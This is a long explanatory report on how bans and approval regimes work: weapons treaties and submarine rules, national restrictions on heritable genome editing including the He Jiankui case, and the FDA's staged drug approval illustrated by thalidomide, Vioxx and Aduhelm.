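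Retaliation can deter only violations that other countries notice, and a secret stockpile is harder to notice than a gas attack. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme even as it signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, which has no formal inspection system. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has one, and by 2022 its members had destroyed 99 percent of their declared stocks under international supervision.

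### Submarines and merchant ships

Under the traditional law of naval war, a warship had to warn an enemy merchant ship before attacking. It could stop and search the ship, and in some circumstances sink it, but only after getting the crew to safety. Submarines could not easily do this because they depended on hiding, were very vulnerable on the surface and had no room for another ship's crew. The London agreements of 1930 and 1936 still required them to follow the same rules.

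German submarines had mostly obeyed the rules in 1914, at the start of the First World War. But Britain had begun arming its merchant ships before the war, and it told their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile and later to ram submarines on the surface. These measures were understandable, but they made it dangerous for a submarine to give a warning.

In February 1915 Germany answered the British blockade by declaring that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. That May a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* and killed more than 1,000 people, including 128 Americans. American protests led Germany to restrict its attacks for a time. In January 1917 Germany lifted the restrictions, hoping to end the stalemate, and the United States entered the war in April.

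After the war Britain proposed abolishing submarines. France and other countries refused, arguing that the problem was how navies had used them, so the conferences kept returning to the old rules. On 3 September 1939 Hitler ordered his navy to obey those rules. Britain again armed its merchant ships, which could now also report a submarine's position by radio. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on several kinds of ship, and it kept removing limits after that. Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

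Navies had to give up much more to follow the submarine rules than armies did to follow the gas ban. An army could fight with other weapons, but a submarine that surfaced to warn its target lost most of its value against shipping. The limit was also less clear, because a merchant ship with a gun or a radio was arguably no longer a civilian vessel, and each side could present its own escalation as a response to the other's. Retaliation in kind was a weak threat to Germany because the British blockade had left it little overseas trade to lose. The strongest pressure came from the neutral United States, and it worked only until Germany decided that winning quickly was worth an American declaration of war.

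Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban on submarines might have succeeded where rules on their use failed. A ban would have been clearer, but France had refused one even in peacetime, and by 1918 every navy knew how much damage submarines could do to an island that depended on imports, as Britain did.

### Comparing many bans

Watts and Crootof each looked for patterns across the history of weapons law. Watts (2015) concluded that a weapon's qualities strongly influence whether governments will accept limits on it. He used six criteria: how effective the weapon is, how new it is, how widely armies have adopted it, whether doctors can treat the wounds, how much it disrupts the existing order, and how notorious it is. Crootof's eight factors include several of these, along with the wording of the ban and which countries support it. According to Scharre and Lamberth, both scholars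 treat effectiveness as arguably the most important factor.

For each weapon, Scharre and Lamberth ask whether governments want a limit and whether a limit can work. Whether governments want one depends on how they weigh the weapon's military value against its horror. Whether it can work depends on how clear the rule is, whether armies can obey it, whether others can see violations, and how many countries must agree. Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian rules on poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. They judge that about 25 were successful or generally successful, six failed outright, and six were short-lived or later collapsed. The outcome of the three oldest is unknown, and the rest had mixed or partial results.

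| Weapon | Rule | Verdict of Scharre and Lamberth |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding bullets | 1899 ban on use | Successful on the battlefield |
| Gas shells | 1899 ban on use | Failed in the First World War |
| Chemical and bacteriological weapons | 1925 ban on use | Largely successful in the Second World War |
| Submarines | 1930 and 1936 limits on use | Failed |
| Landmines | 1980 limits on use | Unsuccessful |
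| Landmines | 1997 ban on use, production and stockpiling | Generally successful |
| Blinding lasers | 1995 ban on use | Successful |

The total makes restraint look more common than it is. The list contains only weapons that somebody tried to limit, and several of the successes concern places few governments wanted to arm, such as the Moon and the seabed. The factors were also derived from the same cases that were judged, so a good fit should be expected.

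Armies have generally obeyed the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, even though these bullets widen inside the body and stop a person more reliably than ordinary ones, which is why police forces use them. Low military value therefore cannot fully explain restraint. Restraint also does not always require a treaty. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet after reports that British and French soldiers were torturing and killing Germans who carried one.

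The two landmine agreements support the finding that a complete ban tends to hold better than limits on how armies use a weapon. But the countries that joined the 1997 treaty were those most willing to give up landmines, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced they were leaving because they thought they might need mines to stop a Russian invasion.

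## Enforcing a ban across many countries: heritable genome editing

Weapons treaties bind the countries that join them, but no worldwide treaty covers heritable genome editing, the creation of children with edited DNA. Most countries with a policy on the practice forbid it, but their rules differ, and some carry no penalty. In 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in China, revealed that he had broken China's rules by editing embryos and using them to start pregnancies. The women in his experiment gave birth to three edited children, and no other such birth is publicly known. By late 2026 at least two American start-ups were developing embryo editing, and Japan had just made it a crime to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

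### Treating a patient and editing an embryo

Scientists usually edit DNA with CRISPR, a tool they developed in 2012. A guide molecule leads an enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA, the enzyme cuts both strands, and the cell repairs the break, often disabling the gene. Base editing, a newer variant, cuts only one strand and changes a single letter of the code.

Doctors can already use these tools on a patient's own cells, which is called somatic editing. In December 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Casgevy, a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. Doctors take stem cells from the patient and put them back after technicians have edited them. The patient's children do not inherit the change.

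An edit to an embryo can reach every cell of the future person, including the eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit it. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) distinguishes germline editing from heritable editing. In germline editing, scientists modify embryos, eggs or sperm in the laboratory without starting a pregnancy. In heritable editing, someone transfers a modified embryo to a uterus. Countries are much more likely to forbid the transfer than the laboratory work.

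Both kinds of embryo editing face two technical problems. The enzyme may change DNA in the wrong place (an off-target effect), or it may keep working after the embryo has begun to divide, so that different cells end up with different edits (mosaicism). Mosaicism makes safety checks unreliable because a clinic can remove only a few cells for testing, and the rest may not match them.

### National rules

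Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020) surveyed 106 countries and collected the legal texts in *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6*. Of the 78 countries with a policy on heritable editing, 70 prohibited it outright, five prohibited it with possible exceptions, three had unclear policies, and none permitted it. Countries differed much more on laboratory germline editing. Eleven permitted it, 23 prohibited it (four with exceptions), and most had no policy.

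Two of the survey's four authors work for an advocacy group that opposes heritable editing. In its press statement, *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, the group argues that a global agreement could be within reach. But the survey left out almost half the world's countries, and it counted documents without measuring enforcement. In a reply to a critic, Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) said they had not speculated about how courts might rule. The documents range from criminal statutes to professional guidelines without penalties. *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* points out that lawmakers wrote much of the existing law before gene editing existed.

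The rules work through several different tools, and each has a gap.

| Tool | Example | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Regional treaty | The Oviedo Convention of 1997, which binds 29 European countries | Most of the world is outside it |
| Criminal law | China since 2021; Japan's new law | Clinics in other countries |
| Licensing of embryo work | The United Kingdom, where a single authority licenses research and treatment | Clinics in other countries |
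| Limits on the regulator | The American budget clause | Privately funded laboratory research |
| Research funding rules | The American ban on federal money for research that destroys embryos | Private and foreign money |
| Professional norms | Refusal by journals and scientific societies to recognise the work | People who do not need their approval |

Since December 2015, the U.S. Congress has blocked clinical trials of heritable genome editing through a clause in the FDA's annual budget, though it has never made producing an edited child a crime. Anyone who wants to test a new medical product on people must first apply to the FDA, which treats an edited embryo as such a product. Under the version of the clause that Congress considered for fiscal 2027, the FDA may not spend money even on acknowledging an application that involves heritable modification, and the application "shall be deemed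 to have not been received". A trial may normally begin 30 days after the FDA receives an application, unless the agency objects, so under the clause the 30 days never start.

The United States therefore has a conditional approval regime in which the authority may not read the application. A sponsor cannot get permission by submitting better evidence, or even ask what evidence would be enough. The clause also blocks mitochondrial donation, which replaces a small, separate set of faulty genes in the egg.

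A House subcommittee dropped the clause in 2019, but the full committee restored it (Roll Call, *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research*, 2019). Nita Lowey, the committee's chair, objected that the clause denied every application without case-by-case review. Sanford Bishop, who had removed it, came to see it as a safeguard until the health policy committees acted. Those committees still have not replaced it, and the House kept the language in its fiscal 2027 bill (Seed Today, *House approves FY27 agriculture spending bill*). Because the clause must be renewed every year, Congress votes on it more regularly than it ever did on the supersonic speed limit, but without an accompanying scientific review.

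### The He Jiankui case

He Jiankui was an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. He recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV and edited their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of the virus use to enter cells. Two of the women became pregnant. One gave birth to twin girls in 2018 and the other to a third child in 2019.

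The experiment met no real medical need, since fertility clinics can already remove HIV from sperm before conception. He's data showed that the experiment also failed to give either twin the natural CCR5 variant that protects some people from the virus, and that one twin still had a working copy of the gene.

Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade what He Jiankui did, but breaking them carried no specific criminal charge, according to Zou and colleagues. Hospitals relied on their own ethics committees, whose members often had no relevant training and little outside supervision. He Jiankui's team got around this review by forging an ethics certificate.

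Several American scientists knew something of He Jiankui's plans. Matthew Porteus and William Hurlbut of Stanford University and Mark DeWitt of the University of California, Berkeley, said afterwards that they had tried to dissuade him. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate at the University of Massachusetts, learned of a pregnancy from an email in April 2018 and objected. None of them went public, and no international body existed to receive a report. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) proposed a confidential reporting system and promised to review progress on its recommendations within three years. It had published no such review by the end of 2025, according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*.

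A journalist at MIT Technology Review, not a regulator, discovered the experiment, and on 25 November 2018 reported on He Jiankui's entry in a Chinese register of clinical trials. Within hours, He Jiankui released videos announcing the twins, and three days later he presented his data at a summit on genome editing in Hong Kong.

The hope of scientific credit had discouraged secret cheating on the 1974 moratorium, but here it encouraged the violation. The court found that He and his colleagues had acted for "personal fame and gain". The same hope also led He to reveal what he had done. A private clinic paid by parents who wanted secrecy would have no such reason to come forward.

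On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou were from different medical institutions in the province. Zhang received two years, and Qin received a suspended sentence of 18 months. All three pleaded guilty. Their offence was practising medicine without a licence, so a qualified doctor who did the same thing might have escaped that charge.

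China closed the gap in 2020 by adding an article on embryo and genome research to its Civil Code and, later that year, making it a specific crime to implant edited or cloned embryos, with up to seven years in prison. Its 2024 ethical guidelines call any clinical research on heritable editing irresponsible for now, but allow for it once scientists have settled the safety questions and there is "a broad social consensus".

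He Jiankui has left prison and resumed gene-editing research without government support, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, Foong's summary of a 2025 talk by the Stanford law professor Hank Greely. He Jiankui says the children are healthy, but nobody has independently confirmed it.

A second, less famous test came in 2019, when the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness. He said he would seek official approval, but he did not get it, and Zou and colleagues report that he has not gone ahead. The rules restrained Rebrikov, who was willing to ask permission, but they had not stopped an earlier scientist who forged it.

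### Who would need heritable editing

The argument over heritable editing depends partly on how many families have no alternative. Couples at risk of passing on a single-gene disease can already use in vitro fertilisation (IVF), have the clinic test the embryos, and choose a healthy one. Whether this works depends on the parents' genes, because a recessive disease requires two faulty copies of the gene and a dominant disease requires only one.

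| Parents | Embryos expected to develop the disease | Can embryo testing help? |
|---|---|---|
| Two healthy carriers of a recessive disease | One in four | Usually |
| One parent with one copy of a dominant mutation | One in two | Usually |
| Two parents who both have the same recessive disease | All | No |
| One parent with two copies of a dominant mutation | All | No |

Only couples in the last two rows cannot produce a healthy embryo, and they are rare. Couples in the first two rows may still not get one, because IVF often yields only a few embryos. Even someone who considers the technology safe could therefore doubt that many people need it. The couples who do need it could use donated eggs or sperm or adopt, though the child would not be genetically related to both parents.

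### A moratorium or a pathway to approval

In 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists led by the geneticist Eric Lander called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable genome editing. The group included Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, who helped develop CRISPR. They suggested an initial period of perhaps five years without any clinical use. After that, a country that wanted to allow a particular use would have to announce its intention, assess the medical and ethical case in public, and establish that its society broadly agreed. Other countries could still refuse to allow it.

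The National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), written by an international commission with members from ten countries, instead described how a country could move to limited clinical use. It would restrict the first uses to serious single-gene diseases, to changes that produce a version of the gene already common in healthy people, and to couples with few or no chances of having an unaffected child of their own. Researchers would first have to show that they could edit human embryos precisely, without unwanted changes. The commission found that no technique had met this standard.

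Despite their different labels, both proposals ruled out clinical use at the time and allowed for it later. They disagreed mainly about which question to settle first. Lander's group wanted each society to decide whether it wanted heritable editing before anyone approved it. The commission explained how to do it responsibly and left each country to decide whether to proceed. A detailed pathway may make approval seem purely technical and give companies a target, but without one, someone like He Jiankui can set his own standard. The organisers of the Hong Kong summit had condemned his work and called for a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" in the same week that he presented it.

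In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research revised its guidelines to move heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted". The society still did not allow it, but the new wording implied that this might change.

In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy asked for a stricter measure, a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing, in the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). They argued that the technique was unsafe, that patients had no compelling need for it, and that the world lacked the regulation and ethical agreement to proceed. They wanted governments to strengthen their prohibitions, funders and universities to deny rewards to anyone who did unsanctioned work, and suppliers to restrict equipment and materials. Restricting supplies would be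 hard, because thousands of laboratories use the same materials for lawful research.

The organisations have an interest in the outcome because their members develop somatic treatments, and a scandal over edited babies could damage public trust in those too. This does not make their safety argument wrong. In a later statement, ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, they asked for safety data from several generations of monkeys. Common laboratory monkeys take around four years to mature, so a study over two or three generations would last about a decade. That gives the ten-year figure some basis, although the organisations did not explain it this way.

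It is less clear how the moratorium would end. The first statement gave a length of time, while the later one said heritable editing must stay off limits until there was strong governance, a medical justification and multigenerational evidence of safety. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, also make the end depend on society reaching a consensus, but nobody has proposed a way to decide when that has happened. If those conditions are still unmet in 2035, the call for a ten-year moratorium could become a call for a permanent ban. It is clearer when the monkey studies would be complete, but somebody has to fund them during the moratorium.

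Greely also favours a ban for now, but for a political reason. He sees no good use for heritable editing, little money in it and plenty of opposition, and thinks a ban today leaves room for flexibility later. The American budget clause is a less encouraging precedent, since Congress has kept it for over a decade without asking what would justify lifting it.

### Companies and embryo experiments, 2025 and 2026

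In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a company, soon called Manhattan Genomics, that aimed to produce edited babies free of inherited disease. She told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do this "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". It closed within months, as did Bootstrap Bio, a California company with similar plans. The two companies blamed money problems and internal conflict, according to an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society.

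In March 2026 Tie launched another company, Origin Genomics, which is testing its editing technique on cells in New York. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that the company wants to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. The company is trying to gather this evidence for a regulator, but the regulator may not look at it.

USC's *Build-A-Baby* reports that another start-up, Preventive, was considering working abroad in places including the United Arab Emirates, where the rules may be looser. The company denies that it is preparing to make a baby and says its work is still preclinical, according to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*.

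Laboratory research has moved faster than the companies. In June 2026 news broke that Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University had used base editing on human zygotes, which are single-cell embryos. The team changed sites in genes that affect cholesterol and fetal haemoglobin, choosing them because scientists already understood them well. According to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*, the edited embryos had few small changes and no large deletions or chromosomal abnormalities. This was an improvement, because Egli's group had reported in 2020 that ordinary CRISPR often made embryos lose all or part of a chromosome.

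Other results were discouraging. The embryos survived when the researchers delivered the editor as a ready-made protein, but stopped developing when they supplied it as RNA. Most of the edited embryos were mosaic. The team thinks it could prevent this by editing five to twelve hours after fertilisation, but considers clinical use premature.

Alexis Komor, a base-editing specialist at the University of California, San Diego, said the experiment may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" against editing embryos in American academic laboratories, and called it a gateway to enhancement. Egli disagreed, arguing that the toxicity his team found could not be justified without a medical need. The agreement was never as firm as the phrase suggests. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon edited human embryos in 2017, and Chinese teams have used base editing on them since the same year. The new experiment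 differs mainly in the precision of its result. Federal money was unavailable, so the team relied on a research institute in Prague, a foundation in New York, a Korean fund and Genomic Prediction, an embryo-testing company.

### What has held and what is weakening

The rule against starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo has held well since 2018. No country has approved heritable editing, and nobody has announced another birth. Greely thinks such work may be going on in secret, which weakens this evidence. Yet the people who most want to do heritable editing are mostly seeking permission, and two of their companies failed without any regulator having to act.

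Two governments have also replaced weak rules with strong ones. One is Japan, whose parliament passed a law on 17 July 2026. Anyone who transfers an edited embryo to the womb of a person or an animal faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026). Researchers may still edit embryos in the laboratory, but they must send the government a plan and wait 60 days, during which it can order changes or stop the project. The law had not yet taken effect in November, when the science ministry was collecting comments on matching research guidelines, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026).

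South Africa is the main country that appeared to move the other way. Its health department issued research ethics guidelines in May 2024 that set out conditions for heritable editing, and Zou and colleagues found their tone more encouraging than that of other countries. But the guidelines cannot override the National Health Act, which forbids anyone to manipulate the genes of embryos for reproductive cloning. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers editing, and no trial has followed the guidelines.

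Researchers are showing less restraint, and public funders are losing influence because private investors will now pay for work that governments will not. Neither change breaks a rule, but together they bring the first usable technique closer, and the bans have never been tested against a technique that worked reliably.

The greatest weakness of a ban is that a single permissive country could serve parents from everywhere. Members of the Montreal Protocol could refuse refrigerators from a country that stayed out, but no government could treat a child that way. Countries could punish their own citizens and doctors for procedures abroad, as the NIH punished Martin Cline through his grants, but they would have to learn of the procedure first. Fertility clinics are the most promising place to enforce a ban. Editing materials are easy to buy, but starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo requires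 clinical staff who know how to handle and transfer it.

The ban has been easy to keep because so far it has denied very few couples a healthy child. Some founders now also talk about taller or more intelligent babies, according to OPB (2026), and demand for those could be much larger. Current techniques could do little to produce such traits, because they change only one or a few sites, while the traits depend on thousands of genes with tiny individual effects.

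## Staged approval: how a new drug reaches the market

Congress blocked heritable genome editing by forbidding the FDA to acknowledge applications for it. The FDA has to read and answer applications for other new medicines, but these are also banned by default. The Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938) reproduces the rule that nobody may put a new drug into interstate commerce "unless an approval of an application" is in effect. To get approval, a company must show in stages that the drug is safe and works. About 8 percent of the drugs that enter human testing succeed.

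### Two disasters and two laws

Before 1938 an American company could sell a new medicine without testing it. Patients had safely taken sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, as tablets and powder. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form, so its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance. The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) notes that medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys, and that a few simple animal tests would have shown that the elixir was deadly.

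Inspectors recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons, but they could seize the product only because of its name. "Elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and this one contained none, so the FDA could treat it as misbranded. The company would have broken no law if it had called the product a "solution". The following June, Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

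The 1938 Act placed the burden of proof on the company, but a drug could go on sale if the FDA did not act on its application within 60 days. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that also seemed to help with morning sickness and was sold in more than 40 countries. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the FDA about a month earlier. In the FDA interview *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, agency historian John Swann says that Kelsey found the evidence closer to testimonials than to clinical data and returned the application as incomplete before the 60 days ran out. Merrell complained to her superiors, who supported her. After reading a British report of nerve damage in people taking the drug, she asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia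 linked thalidomide to severe limb defects in newborns. The drug caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide.

The FDA had blocked the sale of thalidomide but barely supervised its testing, and the drug still caused some harm in the United States. Merrell had distributed it to more than 1,000 doctors for what the company called an investigation, and they gave it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, including over 600 pregnant women. Swann attributes about ten of the 17 American cases of limb defects to this distribution, and the rest to thalidomide that parents had obtained abroad.

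Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill, which had grown out of hearings on high prices and was struggling for support. His staff leaked Kelsey's story to the Washington Post in July 1962, and the bill became law that October. It required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. It also ended automatic approval, gave the FDA more control over trials and required patients' informed consent. The efficacy requirement came from the hearings, where a former drug executive had said that some advertised products did not work. Thalidomide's danger doesn't explain it, since the drug was an effective sedative.

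### One drug's path

The history of Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller made by Merck, shows how the stages work and what they can miss. After testing a compound in animals, a company files an investigational new drug application, which is legally a request for an exemption from the ban on shipping unapproved drugs. At this stage the company still doesn't need the FDA's explicit approval, and it may begin trials if the agency does not object within 30 days. But the exemption covers only the trials the company has described, and an independent ethics committee must approve each one.

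The success rates and average times in the table come from an analysis by the industry group BIO and two data firms, covering drug programmes from 2011 to 2020.

| Stage | People | What it can detect | Share that move on | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100, usually healthy volunteers | How the body handles the drug, a tolerable dose, and side effects that are common and quick | 52% | 2.3 years |
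| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Early signs that the drug works, the best dose, and further common side effects | 29% | 3.6 years |
| Phase 3 | Usually 300 to 3,000 patients | Whether the drug beats a placebo or an existing treatment, and less common side effects | 58% | 3.3 years |
| FDA review | None | Errors in the company's analysis, and whether the benefits outweigh the risks | 91% | 1.3 years |

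Multiplying the four rates gives the overall figure of about 8 percent, and the times add up to ten and a half years. Phase 2, the first real test of whether drugs work, has the highest failure rate. About 85 percent of drugs drop out before Phase 3, so most failures happen before thousands of patients have taken the drug. The FDA is trying to shorten the early steps. Its *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) proposed a pilot programme for faster first tests in people and said companies could save 6 to 12 months by sending only the data that a Phase 1 trial requires.

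In most Phase 3 trials a computer assigns patients at random to the new drug or to a comparison treatment, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which. Otherwise doctors might give the new drug to healthier patients, or see improvement because they expect it.

The size of the trials limits which harms they can find. If a drug causes a side effect in a proportion *p* of users, the chance of seeing at least one case among *n* users is

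1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 3,000 people take the drug, there is a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one in 1,000 people. The chance falls to 26 percent for a side effect that affects one in 10,000, and a single case may look like a coincidence.

Merck applied to sell Vioxx in November 1998. FDA reviewers reanalyse a company's data, inspectors visit factories, and the agency may consult a committee of outside experts. The agency aims to decide within ten months, or six for a drug that might be a major improvement. For a drug with a new active ingredient, that period now starts after a 60-day check that the application is complete. A drug is no longer approved automatically if the agency misses a deadline. If the agency does not approve the drug, it sends the company a letter listing the problems, and the company can fix them and apply again. An approved drug's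 label lists its approved uses, doses and warnings. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses, but the company may not promote those uses.

The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 after a six-month review. Merck had tested it in about 5,000 people, but few had taken it for more than a year. In a 2000 trial of about 8,000 patients, 0.4 percent of those on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected people's hearts, and the trial could not settle the matter because it had no placebo group. The FDA added a warning to the label in 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, when a trial with a placebo group found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, with the difference appearing after 18 months. By then about 20 million Americans had taken it.

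The harm from Vioxx was hard to find because heart attacks are common, especially among older people with arthritis. After a drug goes on sale, the FDA collects reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and companies. These reports can reveal an unusual event, such as sudden liver failure in young adults, but a doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller. Researchers can compare heart attack rates with and without the drug in a trial, but the trial has to be large. If 1 percent of patients would normally have a heart attack and a drug raises this to 1.5 percent, a trial needs about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

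Most withdrawals are voluntary, as Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx was. The FDA can revoke an approval, but it must first give the company notice and a chance for a hearing, and the drug usually stays on sale in the meantime. In 2007, partly in response to Vioxx, Congress gave the agency power to order new safety studies and label changes after approval.

### Why companies comply

Selling an unapproved drug is a federal offence under the US Code's section on prohibited acts (GovInfo). The larger deterrent is commercial, because without approval pharmacies won't stock the drug and insurers won't pay for it. A company can treat a fine as a business expense, but it loses every sale if the FDA refuses approval. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds that the regulator's power is greatest just before a product enters the market and drops sharply afterwards. Vioxx fits this pattern.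 Merck could earn nothing from the drug until the FDA approved it in May 1999, but afterwards it could keep selling while the two argued over what the heart attacks meant.

Large companies also have their next applications to think about. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that much of the FDA's influence comes from its reputation among doctors, scientists and the companies themselves. Reviewers rely on data that the company collected, so a company caught hiding a bad result can expect harder questions about its later drugs. The effect of reputation is difficult to separate from that of the FDA's power to refuse approval. Small firms with only one drug have no later application to protect, yet they run the same trials, so the power to refuse is probably enough by itself to make companies comply.

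### Paying for evidence

Carpenter also credits the FDA with shaping what counts as evidence in medicine, including the sequence of trial phases that regulators in other countries now use. Without an approval rule, companies would have little reason to run most of these trials. If a company sold a headache pill that did nothing, most headaches would still pass within hours, so customers would be satisfied and doctors would see patients recover. A trial could only hurt sales. Even the maker of a pill that works might not pay for a trial, since any competitor selling the same ingredient would benefit from the result. An approval rule requires companies to run the trial before they can sell the drug, and patents let them recover the cost by keeping competitors out for some years.

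In 1962 Congress ordered the FDA to check whether the drugs it had approved since 1938 for safety alone also worked. By 1984 the agency had considered 3,443 products and judged that 1,051 of them, about 30 percent, lacked evidence of effectiveness. Doctors had prescribed many of these for years, which shows how little market use had revealed about whether drugs worked when no rule required evidence of effectiveness.

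The rule also makes information available to people outside the company. AI Now Institute notes that the FDA publishes its own analyses, which sometimes contradict the company's conclusions. But companies still choose most of the questions that trials address. They may compare a new drug with a treatment that doctors no longer use, and they have little reason to test a cheap old drug for a new purpose. A company must post results on a public register within a year of finishing a trial, but *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that the average delay was more than a year for drugs approved from 2016 to 2024.

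### Approval on indirect measures

Trials that measure whether patients live longer can take many years. In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, the FDA created accelerated approval for drugs against serious diseases. A company can win approval by showing an effect on an indirect measure, such as the size of a tumour or the amount of virus in the blood, if that effect is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial.

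Accelerated approval has had large successes. The FDA approved imatinib, a leukaemia drug, in 2001 because it restored patients' blood counts, and national cancer statistics later showed a large fall in deaths from the disease. But accelerated approval also weakens the main incentive in the system, because a company that is already selling its drug gains little from finishing a trial that might force it to stop. Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, and the FDA proposed withdrawing approval in 2020, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

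Aduhelm, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease from the company Biogen, is the most disputed case. In 2019 Biogen stopped two identical Phase 3 trials because an early analysis predicted that both would fail. The complete data later showed that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22 percent more slowly than those on a placebo, but the other trial showed no benefit. None of the FDA's 11 outside advisers agreed that the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. In June 2021 the FDA instead based its approval on evidence that Aduhelm cleared deposits of a protein called amyloid from the brain. Three of the advisers resigned, and the agency gave Biogen until 2030 to complete a confirmatory trial.

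In 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, decided to cover Aduhelm only for patients in clinical trials. Few people bought it, and in 2024 Biogen gave up the drug and ended the confirmatory trial. The AI Now Institute describes insurers and doctors as a second line of defence when the FDA's review is too weak. Here Medicare limited both the harm and the cost, but nobody learned whether the drug worked. Targeting amyloid wasn't an absurd idea, since lecanemab, a later drug of the same type, cleared the deposits and modestly slowed patients' decline in a completed trial.

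Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, companies must report on its progress every six months, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug. Requiring the trial to start first helps because the FDA has more leverage over a company before approval than after. It also makes recruitment easier, because once patients can get the drug from their own doctor, they have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo.

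### One trial or two

For decades the FDA normally expected two successful trials before approving a drug. In February 2026 its commissioner, Martin Makary, and the head of its centre for vaccines and other biological products, Vinay Prasad, announced that one good trial with supporting evidence would be the new default. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) gives the statistical case for the old rule before arguing against that rule. If a drug does nothing, one trial will wrongly favour it 250 times in 10,000, while two trials will both favour it only about six times in 10,000.

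How much this matters depends on how many of the drugs that reach final testing are useless. The table uses 1,000 hypothetical drugs in final testing, assuming that a trial detects a working drug 90 percent of the time.

| Drugs that really work | Trials required | Working drugs approved | Useless drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One | 90 | About 22 |
| 100 | Two | 81 | Fewer than 1 |
| 500 | One | 450 | About 12 |
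| 500 | Two | 405 | Fewer than 1 |

When few drugs work, requiring only one trial means that a fifth of the approved drugs are useless. A second trial keeps out nearly all of these but also rejects nine good ones. When half of the drugs work, the second trial keeps out about 12 useless drugs but also rejects 45 good ones. Prasad and Makary believe that modern biology has moved medicine towards the second case, because companies now understand how a drug works before they test it. The 58 percent success rate in Phase 3 gives them some support. Alzheimer's disease is much closer to the first case, since almost every drug for it had failed before Aduhelm.

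They also argue that two badly designed trials can mislead as easily as one, and that a single trial may cost $30 million to $150 million. That money could pay for a better trial, but the FDA would have to require one.

The new one-trial default was a smaller change than it sounded. The law has allowed approval on one trial with supporting evidence since 1997, as Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* points out. In 2020, more than half of the 49 new medicines had only one main trial, according to BioPharma Dive. Kaplan found that one had been the most common number of studies behind a new drug since 2017. The new default matters most for common diseases, because cancer and rare-disease drugs often had a single trial already.

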